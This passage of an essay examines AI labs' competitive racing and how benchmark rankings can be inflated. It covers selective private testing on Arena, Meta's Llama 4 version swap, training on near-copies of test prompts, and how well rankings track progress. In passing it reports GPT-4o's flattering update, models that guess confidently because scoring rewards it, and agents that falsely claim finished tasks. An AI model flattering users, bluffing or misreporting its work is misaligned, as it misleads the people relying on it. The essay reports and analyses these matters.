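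Even if a benchmark were perfectly reliable, a lab wouldn't have to compete for rank to learn from it. A patient lab can run the same tests in private and compare its results with those of its rivals' published models, without releasing anything. It gets most of the information that way, though its managers can ignore a bad result more easily than if everyone had seen it.

### The game behind "we have no choice"

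All these arguments are about the benefits of competing. Many people inside the labs say instead that they would like to slow down but can't. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that the company had "less of a luxury to slow down" because its rivals could push ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory that a small example can explain.

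Suppose two labs must each choose between patience and racing without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and represent how well each lab does over several years.

| | Rival is patient | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is patient** | 6 for each | 2 for the lab, 8 for the rival |
| **Lab races** | 8 for the lab, 2 for the rival | 4 for each |

If the rival is patient, the lab gets 8 by racing and 6 by being patient. If the rival races, the lab gets 4 by racing and 2 by being patient. Racing is better in both cases, so the lab doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 4 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had been patient. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither lab has made a mistake and neither can improve its result alone.

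The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 8 for racing alone. If a lab that races alone gets only 5, because its lead is short and it has neglected research to win it, then a lab with a patient rival does better by being patient too, since that gets it 6. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. There are then two stable outcomes, both labs racing or both being patient, and which one occurs depends on what each lab expects of the other.

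A lab's choice also depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be patient. If q is the probability that the rival is patient, patience is worth 6q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 4q, and racing is worth 5q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + q. Patience is better when q is above two-thirds. A lab that thinks its rival is probably patient, but puts the probability at only 60%, will still race. Both labs can therefore race out of mistrust even if each would prefer that both were patient.

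A lone racer gets something like 8 if it can turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage, and something like 5 if it can't. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the cost to customers of switching suppliers does not fade. If that is right, a few months in front could win customers who stay for years, and their payments would buy chips that a rival can't match. But Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Customers who stay would also make it safer for the lab that already has them to fall behind for a while.

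### How AI differs from a patent race

Since the late 1970s, economists have studied a similar problem in which firms compete to make a discovery and the first to succeed gets the patent. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm decides how much to spend, and spending more makes an early discovery more likely but never certain. Loury found that firms spend more than would be best for society, because each ignores that its success makes its rivals' parallel work worthless. In a related result, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1980 that competition can make research go too fast, although a monopolist with no rivals to fear may do too little.

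Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985) modelled a race in which two firms take turns moving towards a finishing line. Once one is far enough ahead, the other gives up, and the leader can finish at its own pace. In a later paper, they added uncertainty and found that the firms competed hardest when the race was close. Frontier labs fear being the firm that gives up, and the small gaps between their models would help explain why they work so hard.

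This literature helps explain why labs race but does little to show that the race benefits anyone else. It also assumes a single prize, which the winner keeps. In AI there are many prizes, since every new model reopens the contest and a lab that loses in chat may win in coding. The leader has no patent on its general method, and open models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to the Epoch AI estimate that Yeni Şafak cites. A lab that falls behind can often catch up by copying, so it has less reason to give up than Harris and Vickers's second firm.

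Fast copying lowers the lone racer's payoff of 8. It also raises the patient lab's payoff of 2, because that lab can copy its rival's improvements while it works on something else. If the patient lab's payoff rises above the 4 it would get by racing too, patience is the better choice even against a rival that races. But copying helps the patient lab less than this suggests, because rivals can also copy its breakthroughs.

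Because there are many prizes, the labs also play the game repeatedly. Suppose each lab stays patient only as long as the other does, and a lab that races alone still gets 8 points. That lab gains 2 points once, by getting 8 instead of 6, and then loses 2 in every later round, when both race and get 4. If it values each round more than half as much as the one before, it does better by staying patient. But this only works if the labs can see what the others are doing. Releases are public, but labs mostly keep secret how they divide chips between research and products. With five or six labs, a single defector can also restart the race.

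### Is pressure a justification?

The game can explain why a lab races, but it doesn't show that the lab should. The payoffs count only what the labs get and leave out the public, which might gain from faster progress or suffer from careless releases. Each lab says it is racing because the others are, but its own racing gives the others the same reason. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks. OpenAI was responding to pressure from Google, and whatever it released next put pressure on Google and Anthropic.

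Labs also create some of the pressure on themselves. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, and it owes the money whatever happens to its business. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that revenue depends on how much customers use Claude while many costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash. A lab that chooses to sign such contracts can then truthfully say that it can't afford to slow down much.

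Anthropic also has more choice than "we have no choice" implies, though slowing down would be expensive. It had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. It has also delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. It warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful rivals, though companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, and this list runs to more than 90 pages.

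Defenders can reasonably reply that every lab may give the same excuse because it is true for all of them. With the original numbers, a lab that is patient alone gets 2 while its rival gets 8, instead of both getting 6, and the rival may care less about safety. US labs and policymakers worry that China would benefit. On this view, a responsible lab should keep competing and push for rules that bind everyone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing this way. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, draws a stronger conclusion: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

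The reply works less well if the lone racer gets 5. A lab that races because it expects the others to race then helps make that expectation come true, and convincing evidence of its own patience could change what they do. Outsiders can't observe the payoffs, but they can ask a lab to state in advance what its rivals would have to do for it to slow down. A lab that really is trapped loses little by answering, because it commits only to an outcome it claims to prefer.

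## How a model can rise in the rankings without getting better

Public scores are a check on a lab's claims about its progress only if the lab has to improve its model to raise them, and often it doesn't. A lab can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, which is partly luck. It can also train the model to please voters or to guess instead of leaving a question unanswered, or train it on material very close to the test.

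A leaderboard score doesn't show why a model rose in the rankings without getting better. Sometimes the lab commits fraud by knowingly misleading people about what it tested or how. Much more often, it optimises for the leaderboard in ways the rules permit, and it may even describe them publicly. Labs also make honest errors when they trust a measure that goes up while the product gets worse.

### Publishing the luckiest version

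*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied how labs used Arena's private tests, whose scores stay hidden unless the lab releases the model. The data covered about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers also counted the anonymous models each developer was testing, using about 5,800 battles they scraped between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta was testing another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose that the study grew out of their experience submitting models.

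Private testing can raise a model's score. Suppose a lab enters ten identical copies of one model under ten names. All ten have the same true rating, but different people vote on each, so the measured ratings differ by chance. If the lab publishes only the highest rating, it will probably be above the true one.

The size of the gain depends on the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rating and the true one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 equally good variants scores on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rating, and the best of 27 about 2.0. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. Under Arena's formula, a model in evenly matched battles has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. (This ignores ties and treats the opponents' ratings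 as known.)

| Identical variants tested | Standard errors above the true rating | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

On the November 2026 leaderboard, 26 points separated first place from tenth, so gaining 13 points by luck could move a model up several places near the top, even though users would get the same model.

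Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger Aya model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

### What Arena disputed and what it changed

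LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the difference between the two identical copies was ordinary statistical noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but a lab that publishes the best of many scores benefits from this noise.

Arena's side had a better objection to the paper's simulation, which suggested much larger gains. The paper states these gains inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation mixes up two effects. Some variants really are better than others, and benchmarks are partly meant to help a lab find the best one. The rest of the gain is luck, which LMArena put at around 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 in the table above, so luck alone almost certainly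 can't produce a gain of 100 points. But a variant that is truly better at winning Arena votes may be no better at anything else.

LMArena also said, correctly, that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in. If luck adds 13 points to a model's score over its first 3,000 votes, that bonus falls to about 3 points after 9,000 more votes, provided all votes count equally. But labs announce their rank on the day of release, when the bonus is largest.

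The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues found that a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, exceeded 3.3%. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. LMArena replied that open models had 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%, which it understood to be the paper's figure. Most of the difference comes from which models each side counted as open. The paper gives 29.7% to models whose weights anyone can download and a separate 8.9% to fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%.

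LMArena denied favouring large labs in private testing. It said its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere. Singh and colleagues had found no academic lab using private testing and inferred that only some developers knew about it. Some developers may still have been unaware of the testing despite a written policy, but "secret" is too strong a word for it.

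A model's rank can also change without its maker doing anything. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. They simulated four models that were good at different tasks and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. When they retired one model at that point, the four ended up in a different order than when they kept it. The mix on Arena also changes. For example, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

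Arena has since changed several rules. It weights battles to make up for some models appearing more often than others, and it keeps a public list of retired models. Under its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), high-scoring models still appeared more often. According to the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, models typically have an equal chance of appearing. Beside each model's rank, Arena now shows the best and worst rank it could have, given the uncertainty in the scores.

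According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 a model that a lab has tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" tag until it has received enough votes after release. This rule is stricter than the one LMArena promised in its reply to the paper, which would have applied only to labs that tested more than ten models at once, though it doesn't specify how many votes are enough. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither change, though they would have removed the advantage altogether. As in 2025, the rules still permit labs to optimise by testing several variants privately, with no stated maximum, and withdrawing the ones they don't like.

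### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 for Maverick, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The post attributes the rating to "an experimental chat version". Researchers who read Meta's documentation noticed that this version, which Meta had optimised for conversation, was not the one the public could download.

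The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that two days after the release, LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer and that LMArena would update its own policies. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which warned that the differences in score between models were often marginal. The downloadable version ranks higher on Epoch AI's index, which doesn't use votes. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page puts it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time of its release, which is reasonably good but far from second.

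Developers who chose Llama 4 because of its rank got a different model from the one that had earned it. "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on," the independent researcher Simon Willison told The Verge.

A rumour also spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks' test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, said this was "simply not true". He attributed the uneven quality people were noticing to implementations that still needed to be stabilised.

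In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to launch a start-up, gave the Financial Times a less flattering account. According to The Decoder, he said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

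LeCun's account doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can pick a different version for each benchmark without training any of them on the test questions. But his account goes further than Meta's launch post, which mentioned a special version only for Arena. Readers normally assume that scores listed under one model's name all come from that model. If Meta knowingly let them believe this when it was false, it deceived them, and that fits the definition of fraud given above. The evidence for this is one departing executive's brief description. The Arena entry is a milder case, since Meta named the experimental version and The Verge notes that Arena's rules didn't explicitly forbid it.

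Arena's current policy deals with part of this. A lab that wants a score for a model it is about to release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

The episode also damaged Meta's credibility. When Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reminded readers that the company had manipulated published results before, and treated the new scores as conditional on confirmation by independent experts. This kind of reaction gives labs a reason not to manipulate results, but only if they expect to be caught.

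### Pleasing the voter

The battles that LMArena released give some idea of what Meta's experimental version did well. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reports that voters consistently preferred its answers, which baffled the reviewer, who found them wordy and often wrong. This is one person's impression from reading the battles, not a measurement. It is plausible, though, because a voter can see at a glance that an answer is long and neatly laid out, but has to do some work to find out whether it is true.

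Arena's founders had already tried to measure this effect. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced "style control", which adjusts the ratings for the answers' length, headings, bold text and lists. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one writes longer answers and wins 55% of its votes against the other for that reason alone. The ordinary method would put it about 35 points ahead. Style control adds a term for the difference in length to the rating formula and estimates its effect from all the votes. It can then attribute the extra wins to length and give the two models the same rating.

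Length mattered far more than formatting. After the adjustment, small models such as GPT-4o mini dropped below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Style control can correct too much or too little. A long answer sometimes wins because it contains more useful information, and the model then loses credit that it deserves. Style control also can't remove biases that nobody measures, such as a liking for flattery or a confident tone. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. These votes were biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases by adding extra terms, as it had for style.

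Arena's operators don't see fitting a model to voters' tastes as a problem. According to The Decoder, they think it is good if testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people. This would be a strong reply if people's reaction to a single answer reliably showed what they want from a model they use every day.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version was absurdly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, one of several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. In the post-mortem that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check.

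Before OpenAI released the update, some of its testers said the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But nobody had explicitly told them to look for flattery. Users liked the update in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI relied on those results and released it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

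This was an honest error, and OpenAI wasn't trying to climb a leaderboard. But it relied on much the same kind of evidence as Arena does, people's immediate reactions to answers, and was misled despite having a strong commercial reason to read that evidence correctly. Arena voters usually have even less experience with a model than ChatGPT users do, and they don't know which model they are judging.

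The same tastes can also affect rankings outside Arena's own voting. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has offered automatic rankings since July 2026. These come from reward models, which are trained to predict which answer people would prefer and were built on millions of Arena users' preferences. If the voters like flattery, the reward models will probably favor it too.

### Rewarded guessing

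Benchmarks with right and wrong answers don't depend on voters' tastes, but most of them reward guessing. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models state falsehoods so confidently. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it doesn't know.

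Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and two models can each answer 60 of them correctly without guessing. The first leaves the other 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40 and gets about 10 right, so it scores about 70, but it also gives its user about 30 wrong answers that look just like the right ones.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a confidence threshold of t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

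p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This expected score is positive only when p is greater than t, so guessing helps only if the model's confidence is above the threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would expect 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 from answering, so it would do better to answer "I don't know". In the 100-question example, the guesser would score 70 − 90 = −20, and the model that left blanks would still score 60.

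OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

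Penalties of this kind are still unusual. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Terminal-Bench, part of the Artificial Analysis index, does not deduct points for failed attempts. Artificial Analysis has a separate knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, which deducts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for a refusal. This is the same as setting t at 0.5. In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index that checks, among other things, whether AI agents falsely claim to have finished a task. Kalai and colleagues doubted that separate honesty tests would be enough while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

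Some benchmarks don't need a penalty for wrong answers. A programmer who can run code and see at once whether it works loses little by trying a doubtful answer, but a patient asking about a drug dose could lose a great deal. The right threshold depends on how much an error would harm the user, and leaving out penalties amounts to assuming that errors do no harm.

A scoring rule can favour bad behaviour for some time before anyone notices. Arena's leaderboard for agents used to include a "steerability" score, which measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, while one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the rule in September 2026. Labs that had done well under the old rule hadn't necessarily done anything improper. Similarly, a lab that trains a model on right-or-wrong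 rewards may unintentionally teach it to guess.

### Training on near-copies of the test

Arena is exposed to contamination because its users repeat questions, even though they can ask anything they like. A lab that has many of one month's questions has therefore already seen some of the next month's. Singh and colleagues studied 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere had received from the site between November 2024 and April 2025, and found that an average of about 20% duplicated others from the same month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January, or 9% including close paraphrases.

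Some labs collect far more of these prompts than others. A developer that serves its own model to Arena sees every prompt the model receives, but a developer whose model runs on another company's servers could ask for only 20% of the data. Labs can also collect more prompts through private testing. Singh and colleagues raised the share they collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three variants instead of one.

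To measure how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their training material: 0%, 30% and 70%. They tested all three on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, where GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

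| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while general knowledge stayed level or fell slightly. Against the same opponent, that increase is worth about 200 points in Arena's formula, far more than a lab can gain by publishing its luckiest variant. But nobody has shown that human voters would respond the same way. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so the experiment proves nothing about ratings on the live site. The experiment is still some evidence, because the paper puts the correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's human rankings at 98.6%. That figure is for models in general, however, and the correlation could well be weaker for models trained on Arena's own data.

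The model trained on Arena data may really have become better at the kinds of questions that Arena's users, many of them developers, ask. MMLU wouldn't necessarily show this, because it tests facts, and training on chat data wouldn't be expected to teach a model many new ones. The comparison doesn't separate such an improvement from the effects of having seen near-copies of the test prompts or having learned what style of answer the judge prefers. It does show that a large gain on one popular test can come with no gain on another.

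In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filter against repeated prompts. The site now keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. The filter matches identical text, so a reworded question probably gets through. Arena still gives labs the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models.

Using that data is permitted. Knowingly training on a benchmark's hidden answers and presenting the score as fair would be fraud, but this is hard to prove because the same thing can happen by accident, and the two cases look the same from outside. Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too much text for anyone to read through to check for test questions posted online. A lab that wants people to believe it made an honest mistake, or none at all, can let an independent group search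 its training data, or have its model tested on new questions written after training ended.

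## Do rankings still track real progress?

If rankings follow real ability, a lab that chases them is doing a crude form of good research, because the changes that lift its rank also make its models better. If they don't, much of that work is wasted. Evidence that labs inflate their scores doesn't settle whether rankings follow ability, because if every lab inflates its scores by about the same amount, the scores are wrong but the models are still in the right order.

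The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made the best case that rankings can remain informative despite the flaws of benchmarks. His *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) begins with the usual complaints that benchmarks invite gaming, narrow the aims of research and give a skewed picture of what models can do. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts all of these complaints but argues that rankings largely carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores don't. On this view, a benchmark is scientifically useful mainly for its ranking of models.

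### Why rankings carried over on ImageNet

Hardt's main evidence is the history of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model has to identify what each photograph shows, down to the breed of a dog. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat every other method on it and, according to Quanta Magazine, set off the deep learning boom. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock test data away and use it rarely. Instead, they put ImageNet's test data online and competed on it for nearly a decade. By the end, one would have expected the top models to be good at ImageNet's particular photographs and little else.

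*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked this by running existing models on newly collected test images. On one version of the new test, the 13 models that originally ranked highest all lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points, and none moved more than one place. The first and second swapped, as did the third and fourth, but their original scores were almost identical.

That new test resembled the old one. Hardt's group then built ImageNot, a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it while keeping the same size and number of classes. While people had carefully curated ImageNet, the researchers took ImageNot's images from a noisy crawl of the web and chose them only by how well the surrounding text matched a class. They then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems'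 *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by the same relative amount.

Wrong labels in a test can lower models' scores without changing their ranking. Suppose one model recognises 90% of images correctly, another recognises 80%, and 10% of the test's labels are wrong at random. If neither model ever agrees with a wrong label, they score 81% and 72%. Hardt's group proved a related result, that the best way to rank models is to collect a single unreliable label for each image, without double-checking it.

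This history supports the defenders of competition. Researchers competing on ImageNet found designs that also worked on data nobody had chosen with those designs in mind, so climbing the leaderboard largely meant improving the technology. However, ImageNot compared methods by training every design on the same images. Language model leaderboards compare finished products, each trained on different and mostly secret data, so a lab can win with better data even if its method is worse.

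Even ImageNet became less reliable as models improved. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) corrected its labels and compared models' scores on the old and new labels. The two scores rose together almost linearly among the weaker half of the models, but the link weakened among the best ones. Several models agreed with the corrected labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did.

*LOVM* (2023) found a clearer exception in models that connect images with text. The models' ranking changed from one dataset to another, which a single ImageNet order could not predict.

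### Why language models weaken the result

Hardt himself doubts that the stability of the ImageNet era extends to today's language models, and gives three reasons. The first is that language models train on huge, barely filtered collections of web text, so nobody outside the lab knows how much of a model's training data was relevant to a given test. He compares this to a worse student who crammed for a test and may beat a better one who didn't. His remedy is to briefly train every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. Outsiders can do this with an open model but usually not with a closed one, and most of the leading models are closed.

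His second reason is that a language model can attempt almost any task, so people combine many tests into one ranking. Economists who study voting have shown that no way of combining rankings is perfect. Hardt says that the more varied the tests are, the more sensitive the combined ranking becomes to irrelevant changes, such as adding weak models to the list.

Under some scoring rules, adding weak models to a leaderboard can change which of two stronger models ranks higher. For example, a leaderboard might use three tests and give a model one point for every rival it beats on each. If model A beats model B on the first two tests and loses to it on the third, A leads by two points to one. Then two weak models join. They lose to both A and B on the first two tests, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A now has 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and B has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so B leads even though neither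 model has changed.

A weighted average of scores, which Artificial Analysis uses, mostly avoids this problem, but the order then depends on the weights, because different models lead on different tests. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, the model was ahead on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, and behind on two other coding tests, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on FrontierSWE, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

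Rankings can change much more from one kind of work to another. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* gives the same five companies' scores on two tests. The Vals index combines finance, coding, legal and tax tasks, each weighted by that sector's share of the US economy. CWE-bench measures how well a model repairs security flaws.

| Model | Vals index | CWE-bench |
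|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% | 68% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 58.2% | 55% |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.0% | 68% |

Grok 4.7 is last on one test and tied for first on the other. Of the ten possible pairs of these models, the two tests rank four in the same order and three in opposite orders, and the other three are tied on CWE-bench. These counts exaggerate the conflict a little, because two of the three disagreements involve Claude, which trails by a single point. Still, anyone claiming that one of these labs leads AI in general would need to argue which tasks matter most.

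Hardt's third reason is that models' answers are becoming harder for people to grade. Once a model's knowledge exceeds that of its human graders, evaluators can use other models as judges, but these are biased towards their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this bias using a small number of human-checked answers. However, when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers. An evaluator with 1,000 human-checked answers could add a million verdicts from a model judge and learn no more than from 2,000 human-checked answers.

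These are all reasons to distrust small differences in rank, but they do not show that rankings are meaningless. A model that leads by a wide margin on many unrelated tests is very probably better than its rivals.

### Broken tests and solved ones

Random errors in a test have little effect on a ranking, but errors that favour some models over others can change the order. OpenAI found signs of such errors in SWE-bench Verified, then the most widely quoted benchmark of software repair. In an audit published in February 2026, it examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

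Since OpenAI picked problems with a high failure rate, that figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 138 problems it audited are 27.6% of the benchmark, so the audit found flaws in at least 16% of the whole. A programmer who solved every problem properly, without knowing what the flawed tests required, would score at most about 84%.

The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes the flaws much worse. A model that hasn't seen a problem may write a correct repair and still fail, while one that remembers the official repair passes. A higher score at the top of the ranking could therefore reflect better recall of the training data. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, were broken too. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in which ones people trust, but the tasks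 are public, so its rivals can check the estimate.

Epoch AI had similar trouble with FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 it published a new version that corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Mathematicians had written them with great care, which suggests that it is very hard to write many questions that almost no one can solve and still get the answers right.

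FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, also shows how quickly a difficult test can saturate. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two percentages come from different problem sets, and a faulty answer key may have hidden some correct answers in 2025, but that can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had errors and the best model of 2025 had solved all of them, its true score would have been no more than 47%.

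A benchmark can measure real progress before it saturates. Tier 4 stopped being useful for ranking models because they became able to solve its problems. The SWE-bench audit is more worrying because a lab could have moved up that ranking without its model becoming a better programmer.

### Benchmarks against work inside the labs

METR's time horizon measures ability in hours of human labour, which is supposed to make it easier to relate to real work. But The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also fought to outdo each other's scores on it.

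To calculate a time horizon, METR first has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If t is the length of a task and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

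where k controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR estimated h at 16 hours or more. Its horizon at 80% success was only about 4 hours. These two numbers fit a k of about 1.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. Extending the curve gives a rough estimate. With h at 16 hours and k at 1, the model would be 95% reliable on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% reliable on tasks of about 10 minutes. This estimate goes well beyond anything METR has measured, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on the success rate chosen. Marcus also points out that the chart covers only software tasks.

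The measurements are also imprecise. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR had recently expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). So the method is reasonably stable, but only while there are tasks that the best models fail.

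In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam compared horizons like these with what OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. He found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He says horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and he thinks the gap is widening.

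Naam compares the companies' figures with benchmark horizons that, going by his ratios, are about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 for Google. Both are extrapolations from Epoch's capabilities index rather than measurements, and they rely on a rule of thumb that five points on the index double the horizon. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Mythos. Using that instead, the gap between the companies' figures and the benchmark is 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google, although this isn't a like-for-like comparison either, since Mythos belongs to a different company.

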